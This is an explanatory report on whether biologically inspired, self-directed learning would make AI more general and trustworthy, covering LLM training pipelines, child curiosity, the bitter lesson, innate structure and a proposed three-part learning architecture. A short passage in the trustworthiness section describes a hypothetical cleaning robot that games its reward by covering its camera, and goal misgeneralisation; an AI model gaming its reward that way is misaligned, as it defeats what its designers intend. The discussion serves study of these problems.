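# Does biologically inspired self-learning make AI more general and more trustworthy?

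## What is biologically inspired self-learning?

Biologically inspired self-learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system gathers its own data and decides what and when to learn, in ways modelled on brains, child development or evolution. It differs from how companies build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and software agents. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of simple units with adjustable connections between them. The strengths of these connections, called weights, store what the network has learned. Engineers first train an LLM to predict human text and then adjust it through further training.

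Advocates expect self-learning systems to be more general, meaning able to handle more kinds of tasks and situations. Some also expect them to be more trustworthy. The two claims need separate evidence, because a machine that learned every task quickly could still pursue an aim nobody intended.

### How engineers make a leading model

Companies disclose only the outline of how they train their best models. The report *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives far more detail. The K2 Team, a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models with their data and code.

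People first choose the training data. The team used small experiments to predict which mixture of web pages, code, mathematics and other text would give the best test scores at full scale. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, sends error signals backwards through all the layers and gradually adjusts the weights. The team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the corpus included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, which people did not write. A shorter phase, mid-training, followed on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now generally have such a phase, though developers have published little about it.

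The next phase was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. The rule that sets the reward is called the reward function. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, software tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version acted in an environment such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behaviour more likely. This took 4.7 days. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, looked for remaining gaps, and trained the model on demonstrations to fill them.

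Engineers also step in when learning goes wrong. Long training made the team's small models prone to repetitive loops, so the team added a brief extra stage that used examples of the looping. Mathematics practice made the smallest model's outputs lose variety, so the team alternated mathematics with coding.

Commercial training follows the same outline. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI filtered this material for quality and safety, and added synthetic data from its earlier models and examples of office work that it created with experienced professionals. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a report on safety and capabilities) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by further training towards the values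 in the company's written "constitution". Paid workers help by choosing between the model's answers and by trying to make it misbehave. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits improvements in the model's behaviour to changes throughout the training process, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

A model's weights mostly stay fixed after the final tests. One reason is that a released model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside body's approval. As *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, each of these applies to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, the records no longer describe the model in use. A deployed LLM can still use earlier messages or notes it has saved to a file, but doing so does not change its weights. OpenAI may also train on conversations from ChatGPT and from Codex, its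 coding agent, subject to users' privacy settings, but that experience reaches the weights through the company's data pipeline and a new round of training.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe this arrangement as learning that AI developers have "outsourced" to human experts. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. That is a little strong, since an LLM can pick up a lot within a single conversation, but they are right that human experts do the choosing.

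### How a toddler learns

A toddler with a new toy switches between ways of learning on their own, without such a team. In an example from Dupoux and colleagues, the child may try the toy out at random, imitate another child, follow an adult's spoken instructions, or pause and daydream about what else the toy could do.

Psychologists have documented much of this choosing in children. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* reviews research in which infants preferred to look at things that were new, surprising or moderately complex. In studies collected in *Navigating Knowledge*, 11-month-olds preferred to explore things that had led to unexpected outcomes, and 16-month-olds pointed at unfamiliar objects to find out how they worked. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* cites a count that children between the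 ages of three and four ask more than 100 information-seeking questions an hour.

It is less clear whether choosing helps children learn better. *Revisiting the Object‐Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* describes experiments in which picking the toy themselves helped 16- to 18-month-olds remember its function or its name. *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants' Novel Word Learning* describes an experiment that let infants structure their own information seeking while they learned new words, and found no evidence that this helped them learn.

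The child also learns from far less language than a language model does. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a 13-year-old has met between 100 million and 1 billion words. The largest K2 model trained on at least fifteen thousand times as many tokens. *Baby Scale* (2026) lists the architecture of language models, the way they are trained, and the nature of the data as likely causes of the difference. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these matters most, so it isn't enough reason to credit self-directed learning.

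### What researchers borrow from biology

People who call a system biologically inspired may mean quite different things. One is that the system learns from its own actions. An animal's movements change what it perceives next, so it can find out what its actions cause. Artificial agents that learn this way often also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or plan, and a world model, which predicts what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's actions. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) go further and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, real or simulated, that constantly interacts with its surroundings. They argue partly from the fact that every agreed example of an intelligent agent has a body, but those examples are all animals, which have much else in common.

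Lifelong learning is another feature borrowed from biology. Fellous and colleagues note that biological learning runs on many time scales, from seconds (getting used to a sensation) through hours (adapting a movement) and years to the millennia of evolution. An LLM has two time scales, a long pretraining and then fast use that leaves the weights unchanged. Continual learning is learning that goes on indefinitely, including after the system is in use. Its two persistent problems are catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it trains on new ones, and loss of plasticity, in which it gradually becomes unable to learn anything new.

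Researchers imitate curiosity through intrinsic motivation, a reward that the agent generates itself, for example for novelty or for improving its predictions. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) had simulated robots learn to carry out commands such as "push red cube" and found that curiosity-driven exploration made the learning faster. The choice of reward matters, because a child who attended only to the most surprising events could get stuck on the pattern of raindrops, which is always surprising but can't be learned. Rewarding progress in prediction avoids this problem, since predictions of the raindrops don't improve.

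Children's abilities and surroundings also change in a rough order, and some researchers copy this staged development by ordering training data from simple to complex. The results are mixed. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) draws on the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Hand-designed orderings did not consistently help in the challenge, but orderings that depended on the model's own state had a substantial effect. These may not resemble anything that happens in a child.

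Evolution gives newborns inductive biases, structure present before learning that makes some things easier to learn than others. A designer can build such structure into an AI system by hand or search for it as evolution did, by trying many variants and keeping those that learn well. Dupoux and colleagues want to use this kind of search to find the starting state of their proposed three-part learning architecture.

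The last feature is machinery modeled on the brain's. Some researchers build networks whose units exchange brief pulses, as neurons do. Others replace backpropagation with a local learning rule, which changes each connection using only the signals available there. Neuroscientists think synapses, the connections between neurons, change this way.

Brain-like circuits and local learning rules imitate the mechanism of biological learning. Acting, exploring, developing and learning throughout life are parts of its process, and engineers can reproduce them with ordinary components. For example, the robots of Tinker and colleagues explore out of curiosity but learn by a version of Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. By contrast, a network with a brain-like learning rule may only sort a fixed set of pictures that other people collected and labelled, in which case it imitates the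 brain but is not self-learning.

According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the Atari-playing system that DeepMind built in 2013 partly echoed two findings about the brain: the hippocampus replays past experience, and some dopamine neurons respond much like the error signal in reinforcement learning. The transformer, the architecture of today's LLMs, owes little to the brain, according to the same essay.

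Leading models therefore resemble biology more in process than in mechanism, but not closely in either. They learn partly by trial and error, and they go through stages. But engineers build the practice environments, write the scoring rules, fix the order of the stages and stop the learning before release. A self-learning system would choose its own experience and keep learning after release.

### What "general" and "trustworthy" mean

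A system can be general in three ways: it can perform many tasks, learn new things quickly, or perform well in unfamiliar conditions. Young children combine the last two. They learn from very little data and generalise to many tasks that nobody trained them on, to a degree that still challenges the best AI, according to *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026). LLMs can perform a far wider range of tasks than young children, but they need much more data to learn.

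The dispute is about how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a larger training set cannot by itself prepare a system for real life, which always contains unseen cases and keeps changing. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. This result counts against simple versions of the argument, but it does not refute the argument as a whole, because a short game is a much easier test than years of change in a hospital or a household.

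Trustworthiness has at least four parts. Robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately misleading. Understandability means that people can find out why it did something and anticipate what it will do next. Alignment is how closely its goals and behaviour match what people intend. Corrigibility means that people can retrain it, redirect it or switch it off without resistance.

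A cleaning robot can illustrate two ways alignment can fail. If its reward depends on how little dirt its camera detects, it might learn to cover the camera. This is specification gaming, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designer did not want. If all the dirt in training was in kitchens, the robot might learn to head for kitchens instead of dirt. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations.

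A system can have any of the four properties without the others. A ten-line rule for approving loans may be fully understandable and still serve the wrong goal. A system that accepts every correction will also accept one from an attacker. Robustness can make poor alignment worse, because a robust system keeps pursuing the wrong goal in conditions that would stop a fragile one.

### From Turing's child machine to Grossberg's claim

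The idea of teaching a machine instead of programming it is about as old as AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for human in conversation. He suggested a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Finding a good child machine would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Reward and punishment would do some of the teaching, but they convey so little information that the machine would also need instruction in language. Turing also saw a drawback that bears on trust, which is that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going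 on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent.

Neural networks borrowed the idea of learning from biology and were loosely modelled on neurons. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s learned from its errors. Several researchers developed backpropagation in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 article by Rumelhart and colleagues made it popular. In 1976, Stephen Grossberg, who studies mathematical models of the brain at Boston University, introduced a different kind of network based on his Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART). An ART network compares each input with the expectation it has learned for a category. If the match is good enough, the network focuses on the shared features and refines the category. If not, it searches for a better category or starts a new one. It can do this without labelled data, using only local signals.

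In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2020) claims that self-organising, brain-based networks of this sort are more trustworthy than deep learning, the training of many-layered networks by backpropagation. He argues that deep learning's predictions "cannot be trusted" because nobody knows what the network bases them on, and because an unpredictable part of its memory can collapse during training. In an ART network, by contrast, a person can inspect the features behind a classification. One version, fuzzy ARTMAP, also produces if-then rules that state which combinations of features predict an outcome. Grossberg's examples include a network that learned to tell edible mushrooms from very similar poisonous ones with high accuracy.

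The field did not adopt Grossberg's approach, and backpropagation still trains the leading models of 2026. Grossberg's *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (2025) continues to present ART and related models as a blueprint for general intelligence. The trustworthiness he offers is limited to understandability and stable memory. The slides of his 2020 lecture *Explainable and Reliable AI* list "untrustworthiness (unexplainable)" among deep learning's core problems, using the two words almost as synonyms. A network that sorts mushrooms has essentially no goals, so its success is no evidence that a self-organising agent would aim at what people intend or let them correct it.

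## Why might learning like an animal make AI more general?

Grossberg argues for brain-like networks mostly on the grounds that they would be more trustworthy. Many researchers who now want AI to learn from its own experience argue instead that this would make it more general. They cite the history of AI, the limits of human knowledge, the size of the world and the example of animals. Most of these arguments support learning from experience, but few support copying the brain's mechanisms.

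### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, describes a pattern that recurs across seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computing gets exponentially cheaper, and a less refined method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Search and learning seem to be the two kinds of method that benefit from ever more computing power. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only "meta-methods", which let a system make discoveries for itself, and not the discoveries people have already made.

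The classic case is the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game objected that people did not play that way. Go programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with a value function learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced features that people had designed by hand.

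Sutton chose these examples, and someone else might have chosen others. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies. One examined twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's principles, but what researchers choose to do is only indirect evidence of what works. The other found that general techniques for stabilising training improved reinforcement learning more than techniques designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This fits the lesson, though it has little to do with human knowledge.

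Sutton's lesson does not support imitating brains. He argues that researchers repeatedly made the mistake of modelling their systems on how they believed their own thinking worked. Researchers would have to show that a brain-like circuit, like any other built-in design, improves with more computing power.

The bitter lesson doesn't clearly count against LLMs either. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton calls LLMs both a positive and a negative example. They absorbed enormous amounts of computation by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back eventually. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy partly agrees. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant*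 (2025), he accepts that LLMs lack a single clean algorithm that could be left to learn from the world on its own, because people shape the data, the fine-tuning and the rewards.

Meta-methods are also hard to separate from human knowledge. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in a helpful assumption, supplied by people, that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner.

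### The ceiling on imitation

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that to go far beyond people, an AI system must generate its own data by acting, and its rewards must come from the results. A tutoring program, for example, could learn from its pupils' exam marks instead of an expert's opinion of its lessons. In their view, an LLM that imitates people can reach roughly human competence at many things, but human raters can then improve it only in ways they recognise as improvements. New theorems and technologies are not in anyone's data, and useful human text is running out.

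A thought experiment illustrates the danger of training AI only to imitate people. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world.

The ceiling on what an LLM can learn from people is firm only where people fail to recognize a better strategy. An LLM learns from millions of people and may combine ideas that no single person has put together. Checking is also often easier than discovering, so a rater can reward a good proof they would never have found.

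Silver and Sutton's argument is also only against imitation "in isolation", and leading models no longer learn by imitation alone. Developers already add reinforcement learning in which a program checks the results, as the K2 Team's account of its training shows. One of Silver and Sutton's own examples, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, also combines human data with experience. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. Their argument is therefore a good reason to add experience to human data, but not to replace that data.

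The argument has a bigger gap when it comes to generality, because a ceiling limits how well a system can do a task, not how many tasks it can do. Silver and Sutton concede that agents that taught themselves in simulators mastered board games and video games but did not progress to open-ended problems without a clear reward. LLMs got their breadth from human writing, which contains examples of a huge range of tasks, and the field largely abandoned the earlier approach for that reason.

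Silver and Sutton hope to combine that breadth with self-discovery. They suggest that experience alone might produce breadth, because pursuing even a simple goal in a complex environment may require many different skills. An agent that became very good at the goal would have to acquire them all. This is plausible for an animal that has to find food in a forest, but it depends mostly on what the environment requires, and an agent can master Go without learning much else.

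### Why a finished model might go stale

*AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), from the Alberta AI institute Amii, gives an early version of Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis," in which the world is, for many problems, orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best possible way of acting. Sutton adds in the Sequoia Capital interview that the world must be more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, and one that suited the old part of the world serves the agent badly when it moves into a new part. So the agent should keep learning, and tune its limited capacity to the part of the world it is in now.

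This would hold even if the world never changed. A traveller has to learn unfamiliar streets even though the streets haven't moved.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise the idea in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a small computation running inside a larger one. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. A pattern of cells can act as a computer, and so in principle as an agent, but the world that contains the agent is always larger than the agent, however much it grows.

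They then define a goal called interactivity. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex yet predictable from its past experience. In their experiments, they measured this by how much continued learning reduced the agent's prediction errors, compared with an agent that stopped learning. They show that any agent that stops learning falls short of the best score, but this follows largely from the choice of goal, since such an agent can't gain anything from continued learning. The result doesn't show how badly a fixed model would do at a task such as writing software. In the experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining their interactivity, while deep linear networks, a simplified kind, did better as their size increased.

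*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two requirements for a realistic test of learning algorithms. Increasing an agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any limited size should never stop learning. Researchers could use such a simulator to find out which algorithms cope best in a big world, but not whether the real world is big in this sense, because the simulator's designers would have assumed that it is.

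How quickly a fixed model becomes outdated surely depends on the subject. Its knowledge of current prices may be useless within weeks, while its arithmetic will last. Companies can also update a model in more than one way. Javed counts the code-completion model of Cursor, a programming tool, as continual learning because the company updates its weights from batches of users' data. He considers this inefficient, since someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. When an interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, he replied that engineers had to find and repair the differences between the simulator and the road. Both answers concern the amount of human work involved, and neither shows that a model must direct its own learning to stay up to date.

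LLMs can also adapt within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. Silver and Sutton accept this as a form of learning from experience in a footnote, but Javed doubts that it is enough. He describes people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it again by watching their feet. Their brains have to revise skills that relied on proprioception for decades. It is hard to imagine a robot revising its skills this way with a few notes in a file, though this is only an intuition.

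If the hypothesis is right, an agent that keeps adapting to its surroundings could be general in the sense that it could cope with many environments, one after another. At any given moment, it might contain less information about the rest of the world than a large fixed model does.

Dupoux and colleagues make a more practical argument. Engineers train a system on a fixed collection of data, usually from the internet. In use, the system receives data that differ from that collection, a problem called domain mismatch, and its behaviour becomes unpredictable. They conclude that the system should learn directly from the place where it works, as animals do. They note that humans spread quickly into very different habitats.

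A larger training set covers more rare cases, though never all of them, and it can't fully make up for changes in the world after training ends. The usual remedy is to adapt a broadly trained model to its particular use with a second, smaller round of training. Dupoux and colleagues call this a step in the right direction, but it takes a lot of human work and may fail.

But learning through action often takes a great many attempts, even for simple tasks, as the same paper acknowledges elsewhere. A hospital robot learning on the job may need to open an unfamiliar kind of door thousands of times before it can do so reliably. Unless it learns much faster than today's methods allow, it may be better off relying on the broad training it already has.

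### Animals as proof that it can work

In *Bounded Alignment* (2025), Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its surroundings "productively, actively, creatively, and opportunistically" in nearly every situation that arises in its native environment, however new. The agent does this on its own behalf, and the definition does not require it to do useful tasks for people.

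Animals with brains are the only beings that Minai recognises as generally intelligent. Their intelligence comes from the interaction between a particular body and brain and a particular environment, and they reorganise themselves throughout life as they learn. They also have internal drives, such as hunger and curiosity. An agent in a complex, changing environment that stopped learning would gradually lose its ability to exploit it. Minai infers that an artificial general intelligence will need lifelong learning and drives of its own. (He draws a pessimistic conclusion about controlling such a system.)

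Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. An LLM that could do every job a human can do would not qualify as generally intelligent if it had no purposes of its own. The definition also ties generality to a native environment, so an animal can be generally intelligent yet helpless anywhere else. That is a reasonable way for a biologist to think about animals, but people who want one machine to do many kinds of work want something different.

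Animals prove that a learning system with a body and drives can become intelligent, but not that this design is the only one that can or the best one. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and aircraft then achieved it with fixed wings and engines. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, answers this comparison in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) by pointing out that an aeroplane can't do everything a bird can, such as dive into water to catch a fish. He thinks that what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, and that only a machine built on principles similar to the brain's will match it. LLMs have weakened that prediction by writing and reasoning across many subjects with an architecture that owes little to the brain, though the prediction may still hold for physical skills.

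The breadth of human ability is a doubtful example of what a learner can learn on its own. In the Sequoia Capital conversation, Sutton played down schooling as a tiny fraction of what people learn, and said that squirrels do without it. But squirrels also lack human breadth, and can't build rockets, for example. One of the interviewers later observed that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, while people have accumulated a vast store of knowledge that children now learn at school. Javed agreed that an artificial agent's experience should include contact with human culture. Such an agent would get some of its breadth from human culture, as an LLM does, even if it chose what to read.

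### What animals are born with

The strongest objection to learning like an animal is that animals learn much less than the phrase suggests. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes from such cases that most animal behaviour doesn't come from clever learning algorithms, and that evolution has provided much of it through the way the brain is wired at birth.

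In one evolutionary argument, a species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If the two end up equally capable, the first will win because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when it leads to better adult performance, especially where conditions change within a single lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

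Most innate and learned abilities work together. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. A rat pup already has them when it first explores outside its nest, but the spot each cell responds to is learned and changes in every new environment.

The genome, however, is far too small to list every connection in a finished brain. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has around 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 100 trillion synapses in all. Specifying which neuron a synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is about 137 billion. A complete list of connections would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, or roughly 460 terabytes.

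That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base pair were used for wiring and none for the strengths of the connections. (Zador puts the shortfall at a factor of at least a million, but his own figures give slightly less.) By contrast, the genome of a simple animal like the worm *C. elegans* has ample room to list all of its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses.

A human genome has to rely on short rules. It can encode rules for wiring, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which takes one line however large the grid is. It can also encode rules for how synapses change with experience, and the circuits behind drives and fears. Zador calls this limit on length the genomic bottleneck and suspects it is an advantage. Short rules can't record every chance event in an ancestor's life, so they may capture more widely useful patterns.

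Zador and his coworkers later tested the idea in artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They gave a small "genome" network the labels of two neurons and had it output the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate all the weights of a much larger network. They trained the large network to recognise handwritten digits, fitted the small one to the result, used the small one to generate new starting weights, then repeated the cycle. With a genome network 322 times smaller than the large network, the generated weights gave 94% accuracy before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. When they shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, which shows that it depended on how the weights were arranged.

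A short set of rules can evidently carry a ready-made skill, but at first the inheritance didn't make the network more general. The digit-reading network learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. In a second experiment, inheritance gave a larger network trained on photographs a head start, but the network didn't learn any faster after that.

Shuvaev and colleagues then passed on only some layers of the photograph network to a new network, which they trained to read house numbers. Inheriting the two earliest layers helped, and compressing them first worked better than copying them directly. Inheriting the last layers made performance worse than inheriting nothing. Early layers tend to detect simple features that many images share, while late layers are tuned to the original task, so the result supports Zador's suspicion. The support is limited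 because these were small image-recognition tasks with labels supplied by people, and the compression was thousands of times milder than the brain's.

### How much of the brain learns from scratch?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, which seems to contradict Zador. This includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. These parts at first produce signals that are useless to the animal, and become useful only through learning during its life. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and supplies instincts and drives.

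Byrnes attributes the abilities of newborns to the brainstem and its neighbours, so the colt is not a counterexample. Some developmental researchers likewise think that the cortex has little control over a newborn's movements. Byrnes also points out that the cortex is similar from one area to the next, even though different areas deal with vision, language and planning. A single learning algorithm that receives different inputs would explain this well. His other evidence includes wiring that seems random at the finest scale. If it is random, later circuits could use its signals only by learning how. But much of his confidence comes from how many facts about the mind he has explained with the hypothesis, and other people can't easily judge how much weight to give that.

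In animals that have never seen anything, some neurons in the visual cortex already respond to edges at particular angles. This is a problem for the view that animals learn such responses from experience. A defender of that view can answer that waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and that the cortex may learn from these. If so, the animal's own body generates its first training data, and it is unclear whether to call the result innate or learned.

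Byrnes and Zador disagree less than it seems. Learning from scratch, as Byrnes uses the phrase, allows for a great deal of inherited design, since the genes still determine the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and the signals that indicate to the rest of the brain what went well. A convolutional network is similar, since its weights start out random but its wiring is designed for images that have the same kinds of features everywhere. The genome calculation doesn't settle their dispute, because it rules out a genetic list of the brain's connections, which neither of them believes in. They do disagree about the cortex, which Zador expects to have more useful structure at birth than Byrnes does.

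On either view, an animal directs its own learning under heavy constraints. A system can therefore be both self-learning and hand-constrained, and animals' adaptability can't come from a lack of built-in structure. Dupoux and colleagues agree that no organism starts from a randomly initialised network. In their proposal, the controller that determines when to explore, plan or act stays fixed throughout the agent's life. Artificial evolution would design this controller, but people would still shape the system less directly, by building the environments and writing the measure of success.

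Pretraining can be seen as another source of inherited structure. In a post that MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy calls it "our crappy evolution", a practical way to avoid starting from nothing, since nobody can rerun evolution itself. The comparison is useful but loose, because evolution has to pass everything through a small genome, whereas pretraining sets every weight directly, including those that store accidental details of the text. If Zador is right about this bottleneck, an LLM inherits too much of the wrong kind of knowledge. But pretraining also supplies useful facts that a child has to learn, such as what Paris is.

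Even Sutton doesn't want machines to start from nothing each time. He told his interviewers that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects people to copy an experienced robot and let the copy carry on learning. The remaining disagreement is about what to fix in advance and what to leave to experience. Zador's fruit-eater example suggests fixing whatever stays the same from one generation to the next and learning the rest. Evolution sorted one from the other over hundreds of millions of years, but engineers have to guess, and the bitter lesson is largely drawn from cases where they guessed wrong.

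## How would a self-learning system be built?

Anyone who builds a self-learning machine has to choose what it starts with and what it must learn for itself. Three well-known designs make that choice differently: the architecture that Dupoux and colleagues proposed in March 2026, Richard Sutton's OaK, and a 2022 design by Yann LeCun, one of Dupoux's co-authors. Researchers have built parts of each, mostly for games, simulations and small experiments, but nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system.

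### Learning by watching and learning by doing

Dupoux and colleagues sort learning into two kinds. System A learns from observation, as infants do before they can move around much. Six-month-olds can tell apart the faces of monkeys as well as people, for instance, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. The machine equivalent is self-supervised learning, in which a program splits each piece of data into an input and a target and trains a network to get from one to the other. In LLM pretraining, the target is the next token. If θ stands for the network's weights and f_θ for what the network computes with them, System A's objective is:

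minimise over θ: the average of Error(f_θ(input), target)

System B learns from action. Children don't start walking by copying adults. They roll, crawl, stand up and take a few wobbling steps, and they adjust their movements according to what happens. This is reinforcement learning. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and it earns a reward r at each step. System B looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

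maximise over π: the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as an immediate one.

System A can find abstract patterns in huge amounts of data, but it cannot choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns what its actions cause, but it may have an enormous number of actions to try. A robot can have 200 or more independent ways to move, and even if each had only two settings, there would be more than 10^60 combinations.

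System A and System B can help each other. System A can give System B a compact description of the scene, predictions of what each action would do, and a curiosity reward. System B can move the camera or pick up an object, which gives System A better data. Some of this already works. In one experiment that Dupoux and colleagues cite, an agent that learned Atari games from a self-supervised description of the screen did as well as one that received hand-coded descriptions of the game. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own models of Go and video games and used them to plan. But engineers decided in advance how and when each part of these systems would learn.

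System M, for "meta-control", would take over that job. It would monitor a few summary signals instead of processing images or motor commands. These signals would include how wrong System A's predictions are, whether someone is looking straight at the agent, and how much energy is left. In response, it would open and close connections between System A, System B and a memory of past episodes, and switch each of them between learning and running without learning.

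Parts of such a controller exist. Prioritised replay, a technique in reinforcement learning, makes an agent retrain more often on the experiences where its predictions were most wrong. Some reasoning models learn when to answer immediately and when to search for longer. According to Dupoux and colleagues, nobody has built a single controller that selects data, adjusts rewards and switches modes.

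### An unfamiliar toy

Suppose a household robot with all three systems comes across a jack-in-the-box for the first time. System A's predictions about it are poor. The high error leads System M to turn on the curiosity reward, so System B starts to push, shake and twist the box. System A learns that pushing the lid does nothing and that turning the crank plays a tune. Eventually the lid flies open, which produces a large prediction error, and System B turns the crank again.

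After several rounds, System A predicts the toy well, so the curiosity reward fades. If the robot now has a reason to open the box, such as a child's request, System M can switch System B from exploring to planning. System B then searches System A's predictions for a series of actions that opens the lid.

Then the child presses a hidden catch, and the lid opens at once. System M is built to favor what people point at or look at, so it sends this episode to System A and stores it in memory. The robot still has to solve the retargeting problem. It saw a small hand from the outside and must find commands for its own gripper that have the same effect. Today's robots mostly avoid this problem because people steer them by remote control, which supplies the right motor commands directly but limits how many skills they can learn. A robot that solved it could learn from ordinary videos of people.

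In the evening, while the robot charges, System M disconnects the camera and motors and replays the day's episodes so that both systems can learn from them. Something similar happens in rats when they rest. The place cells for their recent route become active again in the same order or in reverse, but much faster.

All this depends on System M switching at the right moments. If it stopped the exploration a minute too early, the robot would misclassify the box as a musical instrument. If it never stopped the exploration, the robot would keep playing with the toy and ignore the child.

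### An outer loop that imitates evolution

It is hard to see how anyone could write good switching rules by hand, and the three systems also depend on one another from the start. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's descriptions to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose to solve this with two nested loops. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of a genome, and the procedure runs as follows:

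1. The program uses φ to build a newborn agent, with starting systems A₀ and B₀ and a controller M.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment. At each step i, its experience changes A and B under the control of M, which itself stays the same: (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment).
3. At the end of the agent's life, a fitness function gives the whole lifetime a single score.
4. The outer loop changes φ to improve the score, and a new life begins.

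A rule such as "explore until the predictions stop improving" could emerge without anyone writing it. If agents whose controllers happened to work that way scored better, the outer loop would keep the rule.

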